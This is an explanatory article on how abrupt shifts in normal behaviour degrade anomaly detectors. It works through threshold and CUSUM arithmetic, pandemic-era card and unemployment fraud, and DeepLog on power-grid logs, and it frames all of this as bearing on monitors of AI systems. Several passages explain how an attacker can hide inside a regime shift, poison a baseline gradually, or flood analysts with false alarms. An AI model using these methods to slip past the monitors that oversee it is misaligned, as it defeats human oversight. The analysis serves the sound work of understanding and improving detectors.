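# How Sudden Changes in Normal Behaviour Blind Anomaly Detectors, and Whether Monitors of AI Systems Fail the Same Way

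## How anomaly detectors work and what a sudden change does to them

Anomaly detection is the automated search for events that depart from a system's usual behaviour. Banks use it on card payments, utilities on pump and valve readings, and network operators on traffic. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal behaviour, compares new data with it, and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasts this with signature detection, where engineers specify in advance what an attack looks like. Signature detection catches only attacks that somebody has already described, whereas an anomaly detector needs no description of the attack, so it can also catch a new one or an employee abusing legitimate access.

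An anomaly detector needs normal behaviour to stay the same, but normal behaviour often changes. A software update on a power grid's control computers changes what their logs contain, and a pandemic changes where people use their payment cards. A regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in what normal behaviour looks like. After one, the detector is still comparing new data with how the system behaved before the change.

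Developers now monitor AI systems with tools that do a similar job. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numerical states to estimate whether something of interest is present. An LLM monitor is a language model prompted to judge whether a text or an agent trace is harmful. An agent trace is the record of which tools an AI agent called, with what arguments, and what came back. The older detectors are much simpler, and a reader can work out their failures by hand.

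### Scores, thresholds and the arithmetic of alarms

A detector's baseline is the record or model of normal behaviour against which it compares new data. In the simplest case, the baseline is the mean and standard deviation of some daily count. The detector uses the baseline to give each new observation an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the observation is. A common score is the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Some baselines stay as the engineers first set them, while adaptive baselines change with recent data through a sliding window, a running average or retraining.

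The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Because both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report a measure that doesn't, the AUROC. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

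The people who have to answer the alarms care more about precision, the share of alarms that are true. Precision depends on how common attacks are. Write *r* for the attack rate (the share of all cases that are attacks), *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

precision = *r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*f*]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are attacks and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also set one off. When attacks are rare, 1 − *r* is close to one, so false alarms can far outnumber true ones even when *f* is tiny.

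Axelsson's example is a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, so about one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. A detector that misses nothing and flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of the intrusions, its precision is still 58%. But if it flags one harmless record in 1,000, its precision is at most about 2%, however many intrusions it catches.

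Axelsson found no experiments on how well security staff tolerate false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeats old security lore that an intruder should try an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and slow to react. A sudden change in normal behaviour can cause frequent false alarms and slow reactions at all hours.

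### What can change

Researchers call changes like these concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution p(X, y), where X is what the system observes and y is the correct label. For an attack detector, X might be the details of a payment and y whether a thief made it.

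The joint distribution is the product of p(X) and p(y given X), so it can change through either factor. A change in p(X), called "virtual" drift, alters how common different observations are, as when customers start buying groceries online. In "real" drift, p(y given X) changes, so the right answer for the same observations can flip. For example, large gift-card purchases at night may be as common as ever, but most used to come from night-shift workers and now most come from thieves. The term "virtual" is a little misleading, because virtual drift can also wreck a detector.

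Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a method can detect a change in p(X) without labels, while detecting a change in p(y given X) typically requires them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives fraud as the natural case of a change that label-free methods miss. Fraudsters adapt their tactics while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, so p(X) doesn't change and a method that uses only the inputs can't detect the shift.

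Normality shift is concept drift in the kind of harmless data a detector learned from. Anomaly detectors are especially vulnerable to it because they learn only from data that is harmless or assumed to be harmless.

Drift also varies in its timing. In abrupt drift, the new distribution replaces the old one at a single point. In gradual drift, the two coexist for a while and a growing share of observations comes from the new one, as when a company moves its staff to new software office by office. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish both from incremental drift, a continuous change with no distinct before and after. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) adds recurring drift, where an old distribution returns, for instance with the seasons. Recurring drift is difficult for any detector with a short baseline. If the baseline covers only the last thirty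 days, it contains no data from last December when the next December begins.

Hinder and colleagues also note that a data stream has no drift exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically independent. Roughly, there is drift if an observation helps you guess when it was made. This criterion does not depend on whether the change is harmful.

### Fixed thresholds, sliding windows and running sums

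The oldest design is a fixed threshold, which statisticians call the Shewhart chart and which comes from industrial quality control. It compares each new observation with a preset limit and ignores earlier ones. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, note that this is the best possible rule for catching a change at the moment it happens, for a given false alarm rate. But it is poor at detecting small changes in which no single observation is extreme, because it doesn't combine evidence across observations.

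A detector with a sliding-window baseline recomputes the mean and standard deviation from the most recent days and adjusts its threshold to match. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses this kind of detector to look for outbreaks in counts of symptoms. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019), it raises an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days. One variant leaves a two-day gap between the window and the day being tested, so that the first days of an outbreak don't immediately raise the threshold.

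CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, addresses the weakness of the fixed threshold by adding up deviations over time. In the version that Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, apply to sensors, the update rule is:

C(k) = max(0, C(k − 1) + x(k) − b)

Here x(k) is the new observation (in this case a measure of the gap between a sensor's reading and the prediction of a model of the system), and b is a constant a little above the normal mean. Normally x(k) − b is slightly negative on average, so the sum falls back towards zero, and the max keeps it from going below. If the mean of x(k) rises above b, the sum starts to climb. Once it passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

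Xie and colleagues simulate data with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a shift too small to spot by eye. Their version of CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios (how much better the new distribution explains each observation than the old one does), and with a threshold of 2 it detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would be quicker, but it would have produced a false alarm at observation 112. The delay is roughly |log α| divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where α is the tolerated false alarm rate and the divergence measures how far apart the old and new distributions are. For a shift in the mean of bell-shaped data, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

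"False alarm" has a different meaning in the theory of change detection, where it is an alarm raised before any change has happened. An alarm after a change counts as a success, whatever caused the change. If a CUSUM raises an alarm the day after a company opens a new office, it has worked correctly by this standard. By the definition above, however, it has flagged a harmless case, and the person on duty would call that a false alarm.

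### A worked example: the mean jumps from 100 to 160

Suppose a company counts the failed logins on its network each day. On harmless days the count follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the alarm goes off at 130, three standard deviations above the mean. Then the company installs a program that retries logins more often. The mean on harmless days jumps to 160, and the standard deviation stays at 10.

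With a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate jumps immediately from about 0.1% to about 99.9%, because the limit of 130 used to lie three standard deviations above the mean and now lies three below it. Suppose that one day in a hundred has an attack that adds 60 failed logins. Precision is 88% before the change and 1% after it. Since 1% is also the attack rate, a day that sets off the alarm is now no more likely to contain an attack than a day picked at random. Two other measures don't reveal the problem. The miss rate improves to practically zero, since almost every day sets off the alarm. The AUROC within the new regime is the same as in the old one, because it depends on how the days are ranked and not on where the threshold is, and a day with 220 failed logins still scores higher than a day with 160.

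A CUSUM that still has the old baseline does no better. In the old regime, with b = 105 and an alarm threshold of 50, it would detect a lasting rise of just 10 logins a day in about ten days, while the fixed threshold would take about 44 days on average. In the new regime, a typical harmless day adds 55 to the sum, so the detector goes off within a day or two, resets, and keeps going off for as long as b stays at 105.

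A 30-day sliding window goes wrong in a different way. Let *p* be the share of days in the window that come from the new regime. The window's mean is 100 + 60*p*, and its variance is 100 + 3,600*p*(1 − *p*). The first term of the variance is the ordinary day-to-day variance, and the second exists only because the window mixes two regimes whose means differ by 60. When the window holds fifteen old days and fifteen new ones, the mean is 130, the variance is 100 + 900 = 1,000, and the standard deviation is about 31.6. The threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is then about 225.

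| New-regime days in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold | Extra logins an attack can add on an average day before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 130 | none: harmless days set it off |
| 1 | 102 | 14.7 | 146 | none: harmless days set it off |
| 3 | 106 | 20.6 | 168 | 8 |
| 15 | 130 | 31.6 | 225 | 65 |
| 20 | 140 | 30 | 230 | 70 |
| 29 | 158 | 14.7 | 202 | 42 |
| 30 | 160 | 10 | 190 | 30 |

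The false alarms stop after about three days. By then the threshold has risen past the new normal, and it keeps rising until the twentieth day. An operator would probably mistake the quiet for recovery, but the detector is close to useless during this period, even though it is still running and updating its baseline as designed. For about two weeks, an attack that adds 60 logins, bringing an average day to 220, is more likely to pass than not. Before the change, an attack adding a little over 30 would have set off the alarm on an average day, and it will again once the window has filled with new days.

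Something like this may have happened in the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance during the autumn/winter wave* tested CUSUM on ambulance and emergency-department records from that autumn. The Belgian and Spanish data covered only 2009, so the baseline included the pandemic's spring and summer. The paper lists as a limitation that this may have raised the baseline, and with it both the constant b and the alarm threshold, making detection in the autumn later and less reliable. How much this affected detection is unknown.

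The window can also absorb an attack that starts at the same time as a legitimate change. Suppose an intruder starts on the day the new program goes in, and adds 40 failed logins every day from then on. The count jumps to 200. The alarm goes off for about three days, and the staff blame the new program. A month later, every day in the window includes the attack, so the mean is 200 and the threshold is 230. Before the new program, those 40 extra logins would have set off the alarm on a typical first day. Now the detector treats them as normal, and waiting longer will not help it catch them.

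A regime shift can therefore lead to a flood of false alarms, to silence, or to an attack being absorbed into the baseline. One detector can go through all three in a month. The intruder in the example was lucky with his timing, but an attacker can also cause absorption deliberately through poisoning, which means influencing the data a detector learns from so that it later misses an attack. A patient attacker can do this without a regime shift by shifting a network's traffic baseline a little at a time.

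One way to protect the baseline from outbreaks or attacks is to leave out suspicious days. One of the British outbreak detectors that Noufaily and colleagues tested does a mild version of this, giving less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts. After a regime shift, however, every harmless day looks unusually high, so a strict version of the rule would exclude the new normal along with the attacks. The 30-day window would then never fill with new days, and the flood of false alarms would never end. How quickly a detector should accept new data depends on whether the data are harmless, which is what the detector is meant to determine.

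### Why the data alone cannot settle whether a change is harmless

A better detector could partly get around this problem, but no detector can avoid it entirely.

Suppose that in one case a new program adds 60 failed logins to every day, and in another there is no new program but an intruder guessing passwords adds the 60. A detector is a rule that turns a stream of counts into an alarm or no alarm. If the streams in the two cases have the same distribution, the detector must raise an alarm equally often in both, so its detection rate for the attack equals its false alarm rate for the harmless change. Changing the threshold to lower the miss rate by one percentage point raises the false alarm rate by one point, and the AUROC is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the data don't change the odds of an attack. If the distributions are similar but not identical, the detection rate can exceed the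 false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

In control engineering, *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) formally defines an attack as undetectable if some normal operating condition of the grid would produce the same measurements as the attack whenever the monitor checks.

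A strong objection is that real attackers rarely mimic normal data so well, and that better measurement will expose them. An attack that one detector misses may be caught by another. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that a monitor which checks each moment separately can miss an attack on as few as four measurements in a standard 14-node test grid. A monitor that also uses the physics linking one moment to the next always detects an attack on the measurements in that grid, provided at least one voltage angle or generator angle is measured exactly. In a simulation of a ground vehicle, Bonczek and Bezzo designed false speed readings small enough to leave CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. They then caught them by counting how often a test value fell above or below its usual median, which worked because the false readings lacked the randomness of real noise.

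Both remedies, though, depend on a good model of normal behaviour (the equations of the grid, the noise of the sensor), and a regime shift makes that model out of date. Until the model is updated, an attacker doesn't need to imitate any particular known pattern, because many patterns could plausibly be the new normal. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject false data during a genuine drift, so that it seems to come from the new regime and slows or misdirects the system's adaptation.

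Learning theory has found related limits on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from classes that were absent in training. Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to do this reliably, and also gives conditions, which some practical problems meet, under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that the task is often learnable in a weaker sense even where a uniform guarantee across all cases is impossible, and suggests this as one reason why such detectors do well in practice. But even a perfect detector of this kind would establish only that an input is new, and after a regime shift nearly every input is new.

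Breaking the tie requires information from outside the stream, such as a record that somebody installed a program on Tuesday, a call to the customer, or a confirmed label for at least some of the cases. This information takes time to arrive. Cerqueira and colleagues call the wait for a label "verification delay" and note that a long delay makes it impractical to track a model's actual error rate. Operators then watch the inputs or the model's outputs instead, assuming that a change there means worse performance.

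## Fraud detection during the pandemic: card payments and unemployment benefits

In the spring of 2020, shoppers moved many of their purchases online within weeks, and millions of Americans applied for unemployment benefits for the first time. Banks and benefit agencies had built their fraud checks around the old behaviour. Researchers have since measured how much worse some card fraud detectors became. Nobody has a comparable measurement for benefits, but auditors have traced in detail which checks were running, which ones officials had suspended, and what happened to the alarms.

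### Detectors trained before the pandemic and tested after it began

*Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a before-and-after test on card payments. A major French bank supplied 480 million online payments from 2018 to 2021, with 145 features for each, such as the amount, the currency and rolling averages of earlier payments. The researchers dropped cards with fewer than 50 payments and cards on which most payments were fraudulent, then kept only the payments from two unnamed countries, A with 3 million and B with 20 million. They trained each detector on three-quarters of the pre-pandemic payments, then tested it on the remaining quarter and, without retraining, on the payments from 2020 onwards.

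One of the nine detectors, LightGBM, is supervised and builds a series of decision trees from examples of both fraudulent and legitimate payments. The other eight are anomaly detectors, which learned only from legitimate payments. ECOD and COPOD score a payment by how extreme its values are compared with the training data. KNN measures how far a payment is from the most similar training payments, and NPT-AD hides some of a payment's features and tries to reconstruct them.

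For each test, the researchers set the threshold so that a detector flagged exactly as many payments as there were frauds. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed frauds, so a single percentage gives both precision and the share of frauds caught.

| Detector | A: AUROC before → after | A: frauds caught | B: AUROC before → after | B: frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.90 → 0.66 | 21.5% → 0.7% | 0.94 → 0.76 | 17.2% → 0.5% |
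| ECOD | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.5% → 0.2% | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.6% → 1.0% |
| COPOD | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.3% → 0.2% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.5% → 1.1% |
| KNN | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.3% → 0.0% | 0.66 → 0.49 | 0.8% → 0.4% |
| NPT-AD | 0.67 → 0.53 | 1.0% → 0.7% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 1.7% → 0.6% |

In the failed-login example, the fixed threshold became useless, but the detector still ranked attack days above harmless ones. LightGBM's failure is worse because its ranking deteriorated. Each test had its own threshold, so an outdated threshold can't explain the drop. Moving the threshold, the easiest repair, would not have restored the ranking.

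LightGBM's performance probably fell so much because it had learned what separated thieves from customers before the pandemic, and both groups then changed. Researchers had hoped that anomaly detectors would do better, because a detector with a good model of legitimate payments should still detect fraud if only the thieves change. But the customers had changed too: samples of payments from different periods differed more than samples from the same period, and plots of the data for the two periods barely overlapped.

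Thimonier and colleagues conclude that the anomaly detectors withstood the shift better than LightGBM. That is true of ECOD and COPOD in absolute terms, but the conclusion depends on how the loss is measured. In country A, LightGBM's AUROC began 0.40 above guessing and lost 59% of that lead. KNN lost 70% of its much smaller lead, and NPT-AD lost 81%. In country B, KNN ended up slightly worse than guessing. ECOD and COPOD held steady partly because their lead was small to begin with. Being crude may also have helped them, since a payment with an extreme amount is likely to stay extreme when habits change. KNN needs a close match among the old payments, which many new legitimate payments would not have.

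The anomaly detectors were poor even before the pandemic. In every test, more than 98% of their alarms were false. They look for unusual payments, and most unusual payments are legitimate, such as buying a sofa or paying for a hotel in a currency the card has never used. Thieves also try to make their payments look ordinary. The anomaly detectors also found few frauds that LightGBM missed. In country A, LightGBM caught 89% of the frauds that ECOD caught.

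It is unclear how much of the decline the pandemic caused. The bank's data came as two independently assembled sets, one for 2018–2019 and one for 2020–2021, so part of the difference could come from how each was compiled. Two years of ordinary ageing also contributed. The researchers sensibly recommend retraining LightGBM after a shift, but they did not test how much of the loss retraining would recover.

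### Measuring the change itself

A bank can measure whether its customers' behaviour has changed without waiting for its fraud detector to fail. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) did this using payments in Belgian shops on the 92 days from March to May 2015. Taking two days at a time, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, then tested it on 5,000 further payments from each. Accuracy no better than guessing means the two days look alike, and the higher the accuracy, the more customers' behaviour differed between them.

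Hinder and colleagues define drift as occurring when an observation helps you guess when it was made. Training a classifier to tell two days apart puts a number on this. With equal samples from the two days, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of one half plus half the total variation distance between them. A real classifier falls short of that, so a poor score can mean either that the days are similar or that the classifier missed the difference. Lucas and colleagues scored their classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, and used the scores to build a table of distances between all the days.

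The days fell into four groups that almost exactly matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. So even in an uneventful spring, normal behaviour changed abruptly several times a week and then changed back. When the researchers gave a fraud detector the type of day as an input, the area under its precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all thresholds) rose only slightly on average, from 0.199 to 0.204, and it fell in two of the five test weeks.

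The method needs no fraud labels, so a bank could have run it in the first days of a lockdown. But it measures only p(X), the mix of payments, so a high score would have meant only that customers, thieves, or both were behaving differently.

There is little evidence on how many banks had trouble of this kind. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey in which around 35% of banks reported a negative effect on model performance. The 26 banks in the sample held about 88% of UK bank assets, but the question covered every use of machine learning, and the Bank attributed the effect to an economic downturn that historical data could not have predicted. That explanation fits models that predict loan repayment better than it fits fraud detectors. The survey also classed the effects only as "small" or "large".

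### What fraud-detection firms saw in April 2020

Practitioners were more specific, though they offered hardly any numbers. Kahn (2020) interviewed several at the end of April for the Fortune article *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*. Michal Pechoucek, chief technology officer of the security company Avast, said that when a change in customers' behaviour produces too many false alarms, some firms turn the security system off and others raise the alarm threshold, which lets more fraud through. He added that skilled hackers may set off false alarms on purpose before an attack, so that analysts stop taking the alarms seriously.

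A detector can also stop flagging fraud without any change in its baseline, when a manager raises the threshold because the staff can't keep up. In the sliding-window example, the threshold rose by itself as new days entered the window. The result for a thief is much the same, but the manager's change is harder to see in a study like the one by Thimonier and colleagues, which tests the detectors without the people who run them.

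Thieves had to adapt as well. Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai, which supplies fraud detection to banks, told Kahn that they had often tried to buy very expensive items, but some of these, such as high-priced airline tickets, were no longer on sale. Feedzai was now seeing what he called "sugar and rice" fraud, in which thieves used stolen card numbers to buy groceries and other everyday items. Large online grocery orders were becoming normal in the same weeks, so the thefts shifted to the kind of purchase for which there was most reason to make a detector less sensitive.

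Ajay Bhalla of Mastercard took a different view. He said people had moved from shops to websites, but what they bought, which brands they chose and how much they spent had not changed very dramatically. He therefore thought a system that checks the card number, registered address, delivery address, internet address and type of device against normal patterns could cope easily. He conceded that a manager at home who uses a personal laptop and a company card to send something to a colleague's house may look like a thief.

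Bhalla's argument is plausible for changes in shopping habits, because a customer who starts buying groceries online usually does so from a familiar phone and has them sent to a familiar address. Those signals are less reliable when people change where they work. Bhalla makes an exception for cases where several signals change together, and a lockdown produces many such cases at once. Everyone in the article worked for a company that sells or operates these systems, and neither Bhalla nor Pechoucek gave false alarm rates for before and after March. Their accounts are compatible if the firms with richer data had fewer false alarms, but the article has no evidence on that.

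Feedzai responded by retraining its models on recent data. Bizarro said the company now needed only a few months of payments, rather than twelve, and that a large national bank produced tens of millions of transactions in just five days. Five days of payments may well be enough to learn customers' new shopping habits, but they are less useful for learning thieves' current methods, because the bank doesn't yet know which of those payments were fraudulent.

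### Why confirmed frauds arrive late

Banks rarely know at once that a card payment is fraudulent. The cardholder has to notice it, or the bank has to stop the card and ask. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, in a working detection system, the operators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Over 90% of accounts had at least one more transaction within a day, so a thief often has time for several purchases.

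A fraudulent payment is recorded as legitimate until someone discovers the fraud, so a detector that retrains every night on the latest data will learn to treat it as normal. For this reason, Lucas and colleagues left seven days between their training and test data, to match the time that investigators need. Such a gap keeps most of the mislabelled fraud out of the training data, but in the first week after customers' behaviour suddenly changes, it also excludes every example of the new behaviour.

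Some payments never get a label showing whether they were fraudulent. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem from inside Booking.com, the travel website. Investigators take minutes to days to review a case and sometimes miss a fraud, and notices from card issuers take days to weeks. When the system blocks a payment automatically, the company usually has only a suspicion of fraud, because nobody learns what would have happened if the payment had gone through. If a detector starts blocking honest customers because they now shop differently, many of its mistakes will leave no label to learn from. A company can get round this by always approving a small random share of payments, but it then knowingly lets some fraud through.

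Late labels and missing labels affect error estimates differently. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay unrelated to the detector's decision or the true label only makes the estimate out of date. If the detector's decisions determine which labels arrive, the estimate is biased, and waiting longer doesn't correct it. Standard drift detectors that track a model's error rate have both problems, because they use only verified cases.

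Tax and colleagues also distinguish adversarial drift, where fraudsters change tactics to beat the detector, from natural drift among genuine users. They expect false alarms to spike whenever genuine users suddenly change their behaviour, for example during COVID-19 or after a new release of the website. In their experience adversarial drift tends to be gradual, which might help to tell the two apart. That rule is hard to apply to the pandemic, because fraudsters had to change their behaviour at the same time as everyone else.

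### Emergency unemployment benefits in the United States

US states run unemployment insurance under federal rules, and in ordinary times they can check a claim against an employer's records. In the spring of 2020 new claims reached ten times their earlier level within two to three weeks, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the emergency programmes. California received nearly 2.4 million claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as in April 2019, as the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD’s Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) records. (EDD is the Employment Development Department, which pays the state's benefits.)

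A rise in claims can overwhelm an office with false alarms even if the false alarm rate stays the same. At California's claim volumes, a check that wrongly flags 2% of honest claims would have raised about 3,700 false alarms in April 2019 and about 48,000 in April 2020.

The rules for unemployment benefits changed too. On 27 March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for the self-employed, gig workers and others whom the ordinary system did not cover. They had no employer to confirm their earnings, so the law let them certify their own eligibility, and the Labor Department told states to accept this without documents. Congress also added $600 a week to all benefits until the end of July. States backdated claims under the new programme to the first week of eligibility, so a successful applicant could receive months of benefits at once. Almost all states waived the usual unpaid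 first week. In April the White House budget office told federal agencies to put speed first.

Officials had good reason to pay quickly. Even with the relaxed rules, the first payments under the new programme came on average 38 days after the law passed, and the inspector general's audit cites a news report of a man who had lost his home and car by the time his money arrived. But they also knew the risk. ProPublica's *How Unemployment Insurance Fraud Exploded During the Pandemic* reports that the inspector general's office had warned of spreading fraud schemes as early as 1998. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022) testified to Congress that it had alerted the department that self-certification made fraud more likely. Congress did not require documents until the end of December 2020.

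Organised criminals used stolen identities to file claims in other people's names. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in 35 million transactions on about 84,000 debit cards that had received benefits. The researchers used no confirmed cases of fraud, and instead grouped the cards by how much money came in and how quickly it went out. The most suspicious group received about twice as much in benefits as most others, and on average withdrew cash within 14 hours of a payment. One suspicious card took in more than $20,000 in a single day. Thieves have reason to withdraw cash quickly because it is hard to trace or recover, but some honest people without a bank account also prefer cash. The labels "suspicious" and "non-suspicious" are the researchers' interpretation, supported by their finding that suspicious cards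 were more common in places with more reports of identity theft.

U.S. Digital Response's *Validate Identity*, a guide for state agencies, also notes that as some states tightened their checks, criminals moved on to states that were slower to do so.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud totalled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid. GAO drew a sample of payments, compared it with other federal databases and extrapolated. The Labor Department objected that the estimate was probably too high, but GAO stood by it.

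The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2026) gives a larger figure, at least $191 billion, for payments that may have been improper. This includes more than $76 billion stolen by fraudsters, while the rest covers such things as honest mistakes and overpayments. According to The Fiscal Times, the office calculated the total by multiplying the department's estimated rate of improper payments, 21.52%, by the $888 billion paid out during the pandemic. The office's figure for fraud alone, more than $76 billion, is the one to compare with GAO's $100 billion or more.

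By March 2023, three years after the surge began, states had identified $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments, about one-twentieth of the total if GAO's estimate is right. This suggests that most benefit fraud will never be labelled as fraud, whereas credit card fraud investigators get most of their labels after about a week.

### Failed detection or withdrawn checks?

Auditors put much of the blame on the withdrawn checks. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Key Insights* (2021), a federal summary of 44 state audits, calls the reduced controls in the self-certified programme "a direct cause" of the widespread fraud. Some states cut more checks than the law required. Arizona misread the new rules and thought it had to reduce identity checks, and its new payment system started without any. The state's auditor found that Arizona paid $1.6 billion to people using stolen identities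 in one fiscal year. Colorado stopped comparing claims with wage records because its new computer system was late. In the audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 20 of the 50 states that answered had not carried out all the required comparisons with outside records.

Improper payment rates suggest that self-certification was only part of the problem. According to Route Fifty's *States were not prepared to face COVID-era UI fraud, congressional report says* (2024), the rate was 35.9% in the self-certified programme and 18.71% in two other pandemic programmes. Even the lower rate was roughly double the 2019 level, which Khetan and colleagues put at about 9%. The two other programmes also had weakened checks, and all these rates include honest errors as well as fraud.

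California has the most detailed accounts. Between March and December 2020, the state's employment department paid $111 billion in unemployment benefits, including about $10.4 billion to claimants whose identities it later could not confirm. Some of them may have been honest people who ignored a letter asking them to verify their identity. Officials had deliberately removed a safeguard that stopped payment when staff doubted a claimant's identity, because they mistakenly believed other safeguards would do the same job. That decision, which they reversed in August, accounts for about $1 billion.

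The department seems to have paid out much of the remaining $9.4 billion before staff acted on fraud alerts. On each of six days that the California State Auditor sampled from April to June, a daily report flagged more than 1,000 claims. Two employees were responsible for reading it and stopping the payments by hand, until the department automated the process in late July. A separate comparison with employers' records produced 840,000 matches by the end of November, four times the number for 2019. Staff had reviewed 113,000 of them. Because staff stopped payment only after a review, the department probably kept paying many of the unreviewed claims.

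The department also missed some suspicious claims. It didn't start acting on addresses with an improbable number of claims until September, and one address had more than 1,700. Another had over 80, and the department's tools failed to flag 12 of them, which had collected more than $300,000. Nobody has worked out how much of the $10.4 billion came from misses like these and how much from alerts that nobody acted on. The evidence suggests that staffing and policy mattered more than detection quality. Most of California's tools checked claims against records and fixed rules instead of a learned baseline, so they could not go out of date in the way that LightGBM did.

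Thirty states introduced identity verification at different times between March 2020 and September 2021, typically by asking applicants for a photograph of themselves and an identity document. Khetan and colleagues compared states before and after the change and found that payments to suspicious cards fell by 27%, which left nearly three-quarters of the suspicious money still being paid. Payments to other cards did not fall significantly. They estimate that suspicious recipients got $32.7 billion nationwide from the two main pandemic programmes, and that identity verification in every state from the start would have saved about $9 billion. The 27% could be too high if criminals moved to states without the check, as U.S. Digital Response describes, because that would have increased suspicious payments in the comparison states.

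When California tightened its controls, it hurt honest claimants. In September 2020 it had Bank of America freeze 344,000 debit cards without a plan for releasing the legitimate ones. The state also used commercial software to score claims for fraud. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud*, California's Legislative Analyst later concluded that the scoring had harmed several hundred thousand workers with legitimate claims, and advised the legislature to reject further contracts for the software now that automated identity verification was in place.

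## Alarms on a power grid's control computers after a software update

The pandemic changed the behaviour of customers and thieves in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell what made the fraud detectors worse. A software update is a simpler case, because it changes the computer being watched and need not change the attackers. In *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a log anomaly detector on more than 20 computers that a Chinese grid company uses to supervise and control its network. The records covered 18 weeks, from October 2021 to February 2022. On one computer, a system update and a reboot changed the order in which services ran, and false alarms rose from 68 in the first week to more than 3,000 in the ninth.

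### How DeepLog predicts the next log entry

The detector was DeepLog (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017). A computer's log is a list of short messages that its programs write as they work. DeepLog first removes the variable parts of each message, so that "Took 10 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance". All messages from the same line of program code then share one label, called a log key. Logs usually contain few distinct keys. One collection of 11 million entries had only 29.

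DeepLog treats the keys like words in a language and learns which ones tend to follow which. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information about earlier items. The network takes the last few keys and gives every possible key a probability of coming next. With a window of three, the sequence 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 supplies three training examples: 9 follows 22, 5, 11; 11 follows 5, 11, 9; and 26 follows 11, 9, 11. DeepLog trains only on data from normal operation, so the trained network is the baseline.

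More than one message can normally come next in a log. After a program tries to connect to another machine, for example, the next message may report that it is waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore ranks the keys by probability and raises an alarm only if the actual next key is outside the top *g*. The standard setting is *g* = 9, and a larger *g* means fewer false alarms but more missed anomalies. In the collection with 29 keys, DeepLog's first choice was right for 88.9% of normal entries, and the actual key was among its top five for 99.8%.

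If an update adds a message that was absent from the training data, DeepLog will usually flag that message whenever it appears. If the update puts familiar messages in a new order, a key that used to rank first may drop out of DeepLog's top nine predictions. The unexpected key stays in the window for the next few predictions and can make those wrong too. Du and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the logs or the code that writes them, but a legitimate update may change that code.

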